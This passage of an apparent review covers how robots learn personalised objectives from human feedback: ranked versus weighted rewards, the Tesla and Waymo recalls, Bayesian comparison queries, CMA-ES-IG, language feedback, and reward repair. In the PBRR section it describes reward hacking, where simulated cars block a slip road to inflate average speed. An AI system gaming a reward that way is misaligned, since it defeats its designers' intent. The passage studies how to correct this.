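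The samples are too small for much confidence in averages. When two of nine Fans stop using a robot, which could be because of a holiday or an illness, the group's average drops sharply. Zafrani also sorted participants into Fans and Skeptics after hearing what they thought of the robot, so the contrast between the groups' opinions is partly a result of the sorting.

Dropout can distort the results even more. In Lim and colleagues' study, 15 of the 21 people who completed both surveys (71%) would continue using the coffee robot. The true share among all 53 recruits could be anywhere from 28%, if none of the other 32 would have continued, to 89%, if all of them would have. Some of those 32 may have liked the coffee and merely skipped the final survey, but people who tire of a robot are also likely to stop answering surveys about it. The robot asked for feedback after every third drink, but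 only eight people responded, so the team had too few answers to follow opinions between the first week and the last.

Studies of robots that physically assist people are shorter or have fewer participants. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator*, nine students without disabilities each received 60 bites over three sessions. They rated comfort and convenience in a questionnaire after the experiment, so their answers could not show whether they had changed their minds between sessions. The newer home trial of a feeding arm lasted five days, long enough for new situations to arise but too short to see a slow change in health or a habit forming.

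None of the studies described here compares a fixed objective with one that changes with the person, which is the comparison that would help designers most. The Kiwi study had no control group, and the robot changed its behaviour while its reward formula stayed the same. Ligthart and colleagues had a control group, but they compared different ways of holding a conversation and measured children's interest in continuing it.

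In a suitable trial, researchers could give the same robot to a few hundred households and let everyone adjust it for two weeks. After that, the robot's objective would stay fixed in one group and keep changing in response to feedback in a second. In a third group, the robot would vary its behaviour at random within safe limits. Researchers would have to follow up everyone after several months, including people who had put the robot away. The third group is needed because a robot that keeps adapting also keeps doing new things, so people might keep using it because it is less boring rather than because it matches their wishes better.

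## Deciding what a user's feedback may change

Before a robot can learn from its users, someone has to decide what their feedback may change. If a car treats every complaint as evidence about its objective, a passenger who complains at each red light gradually lowers the penalty for running one. Passengers can reasonably decide how gently the car corners, but they can't accept a risk on behalf of people crossing the road.

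A designer can fix a part of the objective, let the user adjust it within a range, or leave it entirely to the user. On a feeding arm, the designer might fix the greatest force the fork may apply, let the user set the fork's speed up to some maximum, and let the user choose the next bite. Fixing too much does harm. If the designer made the fork always stop ten centimetres from the mouth for safety, someone who can't lean forward couldn't eat.

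### How a faster trip can outweigh a stop sign

A weighted sum puts limits and preferences on the same scale, so a large enough gain in speed or comfort makes up for a breach of safety. In an invented example, a car's score falls by 10 points if it fails to stop at a stop sign, and by the passenger's "time weight" for each second it spends at the junction.

| Behaviour | Seconds | Score with time weight 1 | Score with time weight 3 |
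|---|---|---|---|
| Stop fully | 9 | −9 | −27 |
| Roll through | 5 | −15 | −25 |

With a time weight of 1, the car stops at a stop sign. If a passenger in a hurry raises the weight to 3, the car rolls through, because the four seconds saved are now worth 12 points instead of 4. The passenger never asked the car to ignore stop signs and may not know that the setting can have that effect.

Raising the penalty to 100 and capping the time weight at 3 would not be enough if the same penalty applied to passing a stopped school bus. If waiting for the bus would take 40 seconds, passing it could save 120 points, which is more than the penalty. The designer has to set the penalty above the largest saving that any situation offers, but can only guess what that saving is. A penalty that sounds severe may therefore be too small, as with the crash penalties in published driving rewards.

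Ranking the objectives removes the need to guess. The car first compares its options on whether they break the rule, and compares times only if the options tie. It then chooses to stop whatever the time weight is, so the passenger can adjust that weight freely.

Strict ranking also has a problem, because options almost never tie exactly on safety. A car that puts safety strictly first may never set off, since moving is slightly riskier than staying put. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that such a car could give up significant progress for a negligible gain in clearance. Their method therefore treats small differences as ties.

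### A driving method with ranked objectives

Abouelazm and colleagues put safety first, meaning no collisions and no leaving the road. Below it come risk (keeping clear of other vehicles), lane keeping, progress and comfort, in that order. For each action the car could take, a neural network estimates a separate range of returns for each objective, from unlucky outcomes to lucky ones. Starting with safety, the software then works as follows:

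1. It finds the best return that any action offers at each level of luck.
2. It calculates how far each action falls short of those best returns on average.
3. If two actions' shortfalls differ by more than a tolerance ε, the action with the smaller shortfall wins, and no lower objective can reverse that. Otherwise the next objective decides.

Suppose the car can wait at a junction or go. With bad, middling and good luck, the rescaled safety returns are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for waiting, and −1.0, 0.6 and 0.9 for going. If no other action does better, the best returns are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Waiting falls short of these by about 0.07 on average and going by 0.4, a difference of 0.33. If ε = 0.2, the difference exceeds ε and the car waits. If ε = 0.4, the two actions tie on safety, and if they also tie on risk and lane keeping, the car goes because going makes more progress.

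The team tested the method in the CARLA simulator, at junctions that had no traffic signals and had not appeared in the car's training. The comparison car learned from a weighted sum of the same reward terms.

| Traffic density | Crashes, weighted sum | Crashes, ranked | Success, weighted sum | Success, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 18% | 74% | 82% |
| 0.75 | 47% | 31% | 51% | 68% |
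| 1.0 | 54% | 35% | 43% | 64% |

These results are for the best version, which used ε = 0.2. With a looser tolerance of ε = 0.4, the ranked car crashed in 51% of runs in the densest traffic, hardly better than the weighted sum. Another version with the same ranking and looser tolerance compared actions only by their worst outcomes, and it crashed in 74%. The ranking therefore helps only when the software also compares actions well. The size of the advantage is uncertain because each method had only three training runs and the weighted sum's results varied widely.

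The tolerance also sets how much risk the car takes to make progress. Because it applies to rescaled estimates, we cannot read a tolerance of 0.2 as a number of crashes per kilometre, which is what a regulator would want to know.

Even the best version crashed in more than a third of runs in dense traffic. Ranking determines which estimate takes priority, but it can't correct a wrong estimate. A limit that must hold needs a separate check that can overrule the learned driver. Abouelazm and colleagues plan to explore a similar approach, in which outside components would judge whether the car is obeying traffic lights.

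A user's preferences could still determine the order of the lowest-ranked objectives. Someone with a bad back may want comfort above progress, and swapping those two would leave the three objectives above them unchanged.

### Rolling stops and school buses

American drivers must stop completely at a stop sign, though many don't. In October 2020, Tesla gave some owners a "rolling stop" setting that let the car roll through. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, describes how it worked. If the owner had enabled the setting, the car could pass through an all-way stop, where traffic from every direction must halt, at up to 5.6 mph. It did so only with good visibility, on roads with limits of 30 mph or less, and when it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists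 nearby.

Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and then decided to recall 53,822 vehicles. It knew of no collisions. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* confirms that the remedy was a software update to disable the function.

Here a selectable driving style clearly conflicted with traffic law. A full stop gives people some protection when the car fails to detect them, and the owner was accepting the risk of going without it for everyone else at the junction. A defender could point out that the setting's conditions left little risk and that human drivers do the same with less care, but those conditions relied on the car detecting every pedestrian.

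Other Tesla cases concern the system's general behaviour, not a style that owners had selected. Fortune (2023) reported a recall of 362,758 vehicles over faults that included failing to stop completely and driving straight on from a turn-only lane. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) describes complaints about red lights and wrong-side driving, which were still under investigation.

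Waymo's driverless cars broke a different rule in 2025 without any passenger choosing it. Drivers must stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars stopped and then set off too early. Waymo had designed them to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and the software sometimes wrongly classed a waiting Waymo car as an obstruction, so moving out of the way took priority over staying stopped.

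The feature that keeps cars out of the way of buses predated the release, so the wrong order of priorities did no visible harm until engineers changed another part of the software. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report of one incident (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). In November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles to give staying stopped priority, and it filed the recall in December. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

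Correcting the order didn't end the problem. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus. There was no crash, and the investigators had not yet determined the cause of the incident.

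A fixed limit works only if the robot can tell when it applies. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) mentions a request that Waymo halt operations around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. The company could enforce that limit with a map and a clock, so the cars wouldn't need to recognise flashing lights. But Waymo says its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. If that figure is right, withdrawing the cars could mean that worse drivers replace them near schools.

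### When the risk falls on the user

Fixed safety limits on a self-driving car protect other people, whereas a feeding arm mostly endangers the person using it. Adults may normally take risks with their own bodies, even against medical advice, so it is harder to justify making the arm put safety above everything else the user wants.

Suppose a user wants a feeding robot to wait ten seconds between bites. A speech-language pathologist, worried about choking, recommends thirty, and the carer needs the meal to end within half an hour. Letting each person decide what they are responsible for would be more defensible than taking a weighted sum of their wishes, which might produce an eighteen-second pause that suits neither the user nor the clinician. The clinician can explain the danger and propose a minimum pause, which a user who understands the risk can accept or refuse. The carer can say when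 they are available, but their schedule shouldn't shorten the pause.

Some users can't weigh such a risk, or want something today that works against their own longer-term aim. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (*Responsible Personalisation*, 2026) discuss robots in dementia care and rehabilitation that put what they infer a person needs above what the person asks for. The researchers argue that help is justified when it makes someone more able to act, but becomes a problem when it replaces the person's judgement. They also accept that a robot may influence people if it serves those people's own goals, does so openly and leaves room for informed refusal.

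A rehabilitation patient could therefore agree with a therapist that the robot will lift a cup only after the patient has tried to lift it. If the patient later asks for help straight away, the robot can remind them of the agreement and still help if they insist. Someone with dementia may be unable to make or remember such an agreement, so a carer or clinician may have to decide when to override the person's stated wishes. Andriella and colleagues warn that repeatedly overriding these wishes can change people's expectations of who should decide.

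Leaving the decision to the robot is also risky. Overworked staff who regularly hand care decisions to a robot could lose track of the patient's condition, and then nobody would be well placed to notice a bad decision.

### A few rewards for many people

Regulation also limits how far a robot can adapt to each person. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of powered leg exoskeletons for medical use, for which US rules require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A manufacturer could realistically check five policies this way, but not a separate policy for each of 100,000 users.

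PREC, a July 2026 method, learns a small number of reward models, each representing a group of users. Each user labels a few dozen short clips of robot movement as good or bad. The software first uses everyone's clips, without the labels, to learn how the robot's body moves. It then assigns each user to the reward model that best fits their labels, retrains each model mainly on its own users' labels, and repeats these two steps. Finally, it trains one policy for each group.

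Suppose a user labels three clips good, good and bad. Model A gives those labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.336, and model B gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.15. If the two groups start out equally likely, the user is assigned to group A.

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running bodies with 30 simulated users, who weighted qualities such as steadiness and energy use differently. With 50 or 100 accurate labels per user, three or five groups consistently gave higher average satisfaction than one shared policy or 30 individual ones. They also did better for the worst-off 30% of users. Most of this advantage remained when the researchers corrupted some of the labels. In a separate test with 500 labels per user, individual policies gave the highest average satisfaction.

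PREC assigns a user who fits none of the groups to the nearest one. In the example, if models A and B assigned someone's labels probabilities of only 0.10 and 0.08, that person would join group A, although tossing a coin for each label would give 0.125. A manufacturer could use this comparison to identify users whom no group fits, but PREC doesn't handle them separately. On a simulated four-legged body, satisfaction averaged 0.47 across all users and about 0.17 among the worst-off 30%. Part of that gap may exist because the body couldn't do what those users valued, however well the software modeled their preferences.

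Such a user could label more clips until an individual policy became reliable, though the manufacturer would then have to validate it. Another approach is to estimate each person's standard partly from other people's ratings, as film recommendation services do. *StARS* (Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to judgements of whether a robot's action, such as vacuuming or carrying food, suits a particular scene. In its household dataset, 444 people gave about 21 ratings each. The method adjusts a general estimate for the scene to fit the person, and it improved predictions across several underlying models. But someone with unusual standards and few ratings will still get something close to the general estimate. The predicted ratings must also still be turned into a safe policy for that person.

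PREC has not yet been tested with real people or physical robots. It is attractive in practice because a manufacturer can test every policy against the fixed limits before anyone uses it. Feedback then only selects among the approved policies, so it can't introduce an untested one.

### What personalisation can do to its users

A robot designed for an average user also imposes preferences, which may suit few of the people who have to live with it. Letting users choose settings respects them more, but Andriella and colleagues point out that this takes effort and disadvantages people who lack technical confidence. A robot that infers what someone wants can spare them that effort, but the inference can also harm them.

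A person may become dependent on a robot that keeps anticipating their needs, and lose practice and confidence in doing things themselves. This would count as success under measures of engagement or efficiency, and the loss might become obvious only when the robot broke down. Andriella and colleagues cite a care-home resident who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal. This single case shows that strong attachment is possible, but not how common it is or whether it does harm.

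Inference can also preserve a mistake. Suppose a robot records two spilled cups, concludes that its user can't hold a cup, and from then on puts every cup on the table. If the user's grip recovers, the robot collects no evidence of it. The user keeps taking cups from the table, as the robot predicts, so its predictions appear highly accurate.

A robot can entrench a user's harmful habit by learning it correctly. If a feeding arm learns that someone rarely drinks at meals, it might stop offering drinks, which would save time but could leave the person dehydrated. The designer could prevent this by letting the user decline any drink but not letting the robot learn to stop offering them. A user who found the offers annoying could switch them off after a warning.

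Most of these warnings rest on argument and on evidence from other technologies. Andriella and colleagues drew on published research and workshop debates among sixteen experts, and did not run a trial. They suspect that researchers study the benefits of personalised robots more than the risks, so the small number of documented harms is only weak reassurance.

Privacy depends on how the robot learns. A user who sets the arm's speed on a phone gives it one number, but an arm that works out the right speed from facial expressions has to film the user at every meal, along with anyone else at the table.

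## Learning the objective from comparisons

Once a designer has decided which weights a user may change, software can estimate those weights from the user's choices between trajectories. It shows the user two trajectories, records the choice, updates its estimate of the weights, and picks the next pair to show.

### From a choice to a belief

Suppose a feeding arm's reward has two features, speed and gentleness, and the software considers only two sets of weights. Someone who mainly wants speed has weights (0.8, 0.2), and someone who mainly wants gentleness has (0.2, 0.8). Before asking any questions, the software treats the two as equally likely. Trajectory 1 is fast, with features (1, 0), and trajectory 2 is gentle, with features (0, 1).

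If people never made mistakes, one answer would settle the matter. But people misjudge, get distracted or press the wrong button, so most methods use the *Boltzmann choice model*. It assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(chooses τ₂) = exp(β r(τ₂)) / [exp(β r(τ₁)) + exp(β r(τ₂))]

Here r is the return under the person's own weights, and β measures how reliably they choose. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always pick the better option. With β = 2, someone who wants gentleness picks the gentle trajectory with probability e^1.6 / (e^0.4 + e^1.6), or 0.77, and someone who wants speed picks it with probability 0.23.

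Bayes' rule turns the answer into a new belief. The software multiplies its belief in each candidate by the probability that the candidate gives to the answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(w | answer) = P(answer | w) P(w) / Σ P(answer | w′) P(w′)

After the person chooses the gentle trajectory once, the belief in (0.2, 0.8) is 0.77 × 0.5 / (0.77 × 0.5 + 0.23 × 0.5) = 0.77. A second gentle choice raises it to 0.92. If the person then picks the fast trajectory, the belief falls back to 0.77.

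The software's belief depends as much on the assumed β as on the answers. If the software assumes β = 10, a single gentle choice would raise the belief to 0.998. But if the person's real β is 2, they answer 23% of such questions wrongly, and a wrong first answer would leave the software almost certain of the wrong weights. If the software assumes β = 0.5, it would need eight gentle choices instead of two to reach 0.92.

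A designer can't separate reliability from strength of preference using choices alone, because doubling every weight changes the formula in the same way as doubling β. Researchers therefore usually fix the overall size of the weights. A designer can estimate β by repeating some questions. At β = 2, a person who answers the fast-or-gentle question twice gives the same answer only 64% of the time.

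Real systems work with far more than two candidates. The set of reward functions available to the software is its *hypothesis space*. The software often represents its belief as a large sample of weights from that space, each with its own probability, and updates those probabilities in the same way as with two candidates.

### Choosing the next question

A robot that picks pairs of trajectories at random wastes many of its questions. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had software choose the questions for a simulated self-driving car and generate the trajectories to compare, within the limits of how cars move. They used comparisons because people find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or give one a numerical reward. The software approached the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions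 or didn't generate their own trajectories.

One rule for choosing which comparison to ask a person about is called *volume removal*. Each answer lowers the robot's belief in every candidate objective that made that answer unlikely, and the rule picks the question that removes the most belief even if the person gives the less helpful answer. According to *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for such methods, later researchers found the rule ill-posed and identified cases where it fails.

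The feeding example shows one way it can fail. The table lists scores for four possible questions, using the Boltzmann model with β = 2 and two equally likely candidates.

| Question | Chance of choosing the second option: wants speed / wants gentleness | Belief removed, at least | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast or gentle | 23% / 77% | 50% | 0.22 bits |
| Very fast or very gentle | 8% / 92% | 50% | 0.59 bits |
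| Two identical transfers | 50% / 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Slow and rough, or fast and gentle | 88% / 88% | 12% | 0 |

Volume removal gives the top three questions the same score, although nobody can learn anything from a choice between identical transfers. The last column uses a better rule, *information gain*:

information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. A question scores well if the software can't predict the answer, but a person with any particular weights would answer it consistently. The most informative question in the table is therefore also the easiest for the person. The score falls as the software learns. After two gentle choices, asking "fast or gentle" a third time would yield only 0.07 bits. A designer can have the software stop asking when no remaining question would yield enough information to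 justify the user's time.

In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), each participant answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by information gain. Several of the volume removal questions offered two options that people couldn't tell apart. Participants then compared the behaviour learned by each method in a driving task and a throwing task, and significantly preferred the behaviour learned with information gain. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) found that simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain, especially early on. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık puts the improvement at tenfold over the methods of the time, though he is one of the method's inventors.

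Even when questions are well chosen, a person may have to answer many of them. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) found 70 questions enough for safe and sensible driving in one scenario where the speed was fixed and the car only had to steer. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), ten people each answered 150 questions about driving and another 150 about throwing. The methods in both papers choose questions in batches, because searching for the best question after every answer keeps people waiting. The software has to vary the questions in each batch, or it may ask nearly the same one ten times.

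A car can also wait to ask questions until the answer matters. The method in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) asks them during the drive. For example, if it hasn't yet learned how aggressively the person likes to drive, it might ask whether to slow down behind another vehicle or overtake it. In the simulated driving tests, it needed fewer questions on average than two other methods and scored higher. The designer of a real car would also have to make sure that somebody could answer in time, and that the car had a safe default if nobody did.

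### Ties, mistakes and missing features

Someone who sees no difference between two transfers but has to choose will pick one at random. In the feeding example, the software would still move its belief from 0.5 to 0.77. An "about the same" button prevents this, and that answer is evidence for weights under which the two options are nearly equal. Bıyık's group let people show how much more they liked one option. Their software can also ask whether the person wants more or less of something, such as speed.

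Occasional slips do limited harm because later answers tend to outweigh them, but errors that all go the same way don't cancel out. A tired user who always presses the left-hand button will teach the arm whatever appears on the left. Swapping the sides turns this habit into random noise, but the software also has to lower β late in the session, or it will give those answers as much weight as early ones.

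More answers can't help if the reward model can't represent the person's real preference. If a feeding arm's reward includes the fork's stopping distance multiplied by a single weight, the best distance is always the nearest or farthest allowed, even when the user wants something in between. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) tested a more flexible model that can learn such preferences. It predicted 74% of people's choices, compared with 62% for a linear reward. The flexible model also predicted only 62% when its questions were chosen at random, so the choice of questions mattered too. On average, people rated the flexible model's behaviour 6.9 and the linear model's 3.4. The linear model did well only when someone's preferred target was near the edge.

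*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* describes a user who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but strongly dislikes one that is both fast and silent, because it startles them. The paper presents this as a preference that doesn't fit a consistent ranking, but a simpler explanation is that the reward lacks a feature. A reward based only on separate weights for speed and silence would rank the fast, silent robot highest. Adding a penalty for that combination would describe the user correctly.

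### A robot that seems not to learn

A robot that chooses comparisons to maximise information gain shows options that its current estimate rates as equal but that differ as much as possible in other ways. In a linear model, these options tend to be mediocre. The robot therefore keeps showing mediocre behaviour even as its estimate improves, and the person may conclude that it is ignoring them.

CMA-ES-IG (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy with Information Gain) is meant to fix this. Dennler, Shi and colleagues introduced it in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024) and tested it further in *Improving through Interaction* (2025). It builds on CMA-ES, an older search method that samples behaviours from a probability distribution and shifts the distribution towards whatever the person ranks highly. Because the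 distribution also narrows as it shifts, CMA-ES often shows people options that look alike. CMA-ES-IG instead takes many samples, sorts them into groups and shows the centre of each group, so the options improve from round to round but remain easy to tell apart.

The team first tried the methods on simulated users, each of whom ranked four options 30 times. The table shows how closely the estimated weights matched the true ones, averaged over the 30 rounds. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

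| Number of features | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

With few features, information gain learned more accurately, but the behaviours it showed were much worse to watch. In the 2024 simulations with 8, 16 and 32 features, their average reward was almost zero, compared with 0.53 to 0.75 for CMA-ES-IG. Information gain was also slower, taking over two seconds to produce a question about 16 features, while CMA-ES-IG took about 0.004 seconds. According to the 2025 paper, CMA-ES-IG came within 0.03 of the other methods' accuracy on four simulated robot tasks, but the paper's own averages show a larger gap on one of them, choosing a robot's voice, where CMA-ES-IG scored 0.80 and information gain 0.85.

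Both papers report the same study with real robots. Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 taught a robot arm to hand them a marker, a cup and a spoon. They also taught Blossom, a small tabletop robot, to express happiness, sadness and anger through gestures. In each round they ranked three movements. They used each method for about five minutes at a time, without knowing its name, and then rated it from 0 to 8. To measure responsiveness, the researchers asked them how much they agreed with statements such as "The robot's behavior has changed over time because of my interaction with it."

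| | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seemed to adapt (0–8) | 4.48 | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| Easy to teach (0–8) | 5.13 | 4.87 | 5.50 |
| Overall rank (2 is best, 0 is worst) | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.48 |

People rated CMA-ES-IG as significantly more adaptive than both CMA-ES and information gain, and significantly easier to use than CMA-ES. They also rated it easier to use than information gain, but that difference was not significant. People clearly preferred CMA-ES-IG overall, although the differences in the ratings were well under one point.

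The arm's behaviour had four features and Blossom's had six. Information gain had been more accurate in simulations with so few features, but people ranked it last. Participants could check the robot's progress at any time by pressing a button to see its current estimate of the best behaviour, but this evidently didn't make up for the mediocre options. The study did not measure which method learned people's preferences most accurately, so a designer can't conclude that the most popular method also produced the best handovers.

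If people feel that the robot responds, they may keep answering long enough to teach it something, which would justify a small loss of accuracy. But the participants were young people at a university who taught each robot for a few minutes. Dennler and colleagues want to repeat the work with people who have motor impairments, some of whom would have to give their rankings by eye movements, breath-operated switches or voice.

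### Answers in ordinary language

*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* recruited ten adults with paralysis, whose conditions included stroke, spinal cord injury and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. They watched videos of a robot working in a kitchen and gave their preferences through a questionnaire, pairwise comparisons and comments in their own words.

| Method | Average time | What people completed |
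|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | All of it |
| Comparisons | 30 min, the limit | About 41 of 153 |
| Own words | 6 min 16 s | 4 to 226 words |

At that pace, all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours, and the 70 questions used to teach a car to steer would take about 50 minutes. On a standard workload survey, people rated comments as less demanding than comparisons in every respect. They also rated comments as less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, but gave them slightly higher average scores for effort and frustration. The researchers attribute those higher scores to one participant who was exhausted from doing the comparisons just beforehand.

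However, the test put comparisons at a disadvantage because the software used every possible pair instead of choosing informative ones. The researchers argue that even well-chosen comparisons would be too demanding for people with severe impairments, but they didn't test any. Their results show that exhaustive comparison is a bad idea for this group, but not how well twenty well-chosen comparisons would have worked.

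A language model goes through the task phase by phase and sorts the person's comments into the categories that occupational therapists use. It then writes a default setting for each aspect of the robot's behaviour, with exceptions and reasons. For example, the robot might normally keep a medium distance but stay farther away when it approaches from the side, because the user said that side approaches made them uncomfortable. The model converts these statements into yes-or-no decision trees. The system runs this process ten times, and a second language model picks the version with the fewest structural faults. If every version has faults, a person has to review the result.

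A robot can learn what was wrong, when, and why from a comment, but only which option was better from a comparison. Bıyık reports that learning from language took almost half as long as learning from comparisons, partly because people had to watch only one trajectory at a time. The kitchen system's rules are also easy to read, so a user or therapist can spot a mistake. But unlike a belief over weights, the rules don't record uncertainty. The system can turn a passing remark into a firm rule, and the second model checks only whether the rules are well formed, not whether they suit the person.

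Three occupational therapists judged the rules safe and true to what the participants had said, and the participants mostly agreed that the settings were appropriate. Nobody compared the resulting behaviour with what the questionnaire or the comparisons would have produced, and no robot carried out the rules. For now, the reason to prefer comments is that they are less tiring. The study excluded people who could neither speak nor type, and for some of them choosing between two videos with a switch may be the only practical method.

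### Repairing a written reward

Another way to need fewer answers is to start from a reward that somebody has already written. A hand-written reward is often right about most situations and badly wrong about a few. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and learn a correction to it. Their method, *Preference-Based Reward Repair* (PBRR), uses

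repaired reward = written reward + g

where g is a neural network that starts at zero. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record trajectories from that policy and from a reference policy, such as the robot's previous software.
3. Ask a person which trajectory in each pair is better.
4. Adjust g to fit all the answers so far.

Comparing the new policy with a reference shows where the robot scores well while behaving badly. The next step is to choose how to change the reward. The published town-driving reward, for instance, scored a car that crashed halfway along its route above one that stayed parked. If a person prefers the parked car, the software could raise the reward for parking or lower the reward for crashing. Raising the reward for parking might also reward the car for standing still in traffic.

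PBRR therefore favours lowering the reward of the rejected trajectory, by penalising any correction to the one the person preferred. If the written reward already ranked a pair correctly, PBRR penalises corrections to both trajectories. These penalties fade over the rounds, so the method can still raise rewards where the written reward is too low.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated problems. In one, the written reward was the average speed of traffic, so a fleet of self-driving cars blocked a slip road to stop other vehicles from joining the motorway. The others involved setting pandemic restrictions, choosing insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and watering tomatoes with a robot in a toy world. After two rounds of repair, PBRR did substantially better than every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, on three of the four problems. On the traffic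 problem, it only matched learning from scratch. By the end, it had equalled or beaten every alternative on all four.

Both parts of the method contributed. Without the penalties on g, results were worse and less stable. Other repair methods given the same penalties needed more answers on every problem except traffic. PBRR also did well with a random reference policy, so the method doesn't need a good one. On the insulin problem, however, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse. The repair had fixed the faults that earlier policies exploited, but not all the faults that longer training could find.

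The researchers simulated the answers from each problem's true reward with the Boltzmann model, because collecting enough answers from experts would have cost too much. They ran each method only three times. The results are good evidence that correcting a mostly sound reward takes less feedback than learning one from scratch, but they don't show how many answers a tired user would have to give. A correction can also introduce new faults, so a designer should compare the crash with the parked car again after every correction, and keep fixed safety limits outside the part that g can change.

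Liu and Chen (2022), in *Task Decoupling in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Human-Robot Interaction*, use a written reward differently, on a simulated feeding robot. Everyone wants the food to reach the mouth without spilling, so a rough written reward covers that part, and comparisons supply the user's preferences about matters such as force and speed. The written part counts less and less as training goes on:

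reward at step t = λ₀ × (T − t)/T × written reward + learned reward

By the last step, T, only the learned reward is left, so a crude written reward can't distort the final behaviour. But the learned reward must by then include everything that matters, such as not spilling, whereas PBRR keeps the written reward permanently. In simulations, combining the two rewards this way clearly improved on learning from comparisons alone and was less affected by irrational answers.

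### What people judge when they compare clips

All these methods need a theory of what people judge when they compare two trajectories. The usual version of the Boltzmann model assumes people add up the reward in each one. A rival theory is that people judge regret, which here means how far the robot fell short of the best it could have done.

The theories differ most for short clips. Suppose a feeding arm loses one point a second and needs ten seconds to bring a bite to the mouth. A person watches two five-second clips that start with the fork at the plate.

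| Clip | Reward collected | Best return still possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork moves steadily towards the mouth | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Fork stays at the plate | −5 | −10 | 5 |

Both clips collect the same reward, so the usual model predicts that people will pick each one half the time. Nearly everyone would pick the moving fork, as the regret model predicts. Software that relies on the usual model can fit that choice only by assigning value to the movement towards the mouth itself. An arm trained this way may approach the mouth repeatedly without delivering food. Marklund and colleagues warn about this confusion of means with ends.

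The theories also differ in how they account for luck. A car that overtakes on a blind bend without crashing earns a good reward for a quick trip. Its regret is still high, because overtaking there was a bad decision whatever happened next. Passengers could therefore give opposite answers about the same two clips, depending on whether they judge outcomes or decisions.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that a 2022 study by Knox and others found that regret predicted people's choices between short clips better than the sum of rewards did. Hatgis-Kessell worked on both papers, so this is not independent support, but the fork example gives a reason to expect the result. The team acknowledges that it is unclear whether people also judge complete trajectories by regret.

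The main practical objection to regret is that calculating it requires knowing the best possible behaviour, which is often what the designer is trying to find. In the PBRR experiments, calculating regret took too much computation, so the simulated answers were based on the sum of rewards instead. One of the paper's proofs does assume that people answer by regret, and that they never make mistakes. It shows that once repairs stop changing the robot's behaviour, that behaviour is at least as good as the reference policy's.

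Users may not know the best possible behaviour either. Someone new to a feeding arm can't tell whether a pause in front of their mouth is avoidable or is the time the camera needs to find their face. As they learn what the arm can do, their standard may rise, and an answer they gave in the first week may no longer reflect what they want.

A designer can avoid much of the dispute by showing complete trajectories. If two of them start and end in the same situations and chance plays no part, both theories predict the same choice. For a feeding arm, that means showing a whole bite, from plate to mouth and back. But this takes longer to watch, and the software has to work out which moment of the bite decided the answer. A half-hour car journey is too long to show in full. The designer could instead ask some passengers to compare short clips that have equal total reward but leave the car in better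 or worse positions, and see which theory predicts their choices.

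## Learning the objective from corrections and other reactions

A robot that learns from comparisons has to ask for them, but people also react without being asked. Someone who dislikes how a feeding arm moves may push it away, tell it to slow down or press the stop button, and a driver who dislikes what a car is doing may take the wheel. People react this way at the moment something is wrong, and would do so even if the robot learned nothing from it. These reactions are harder to interpret than comparisons, because a push doesn't show what the person objected to or what else they might have done.

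### Treating a reaction as a choice

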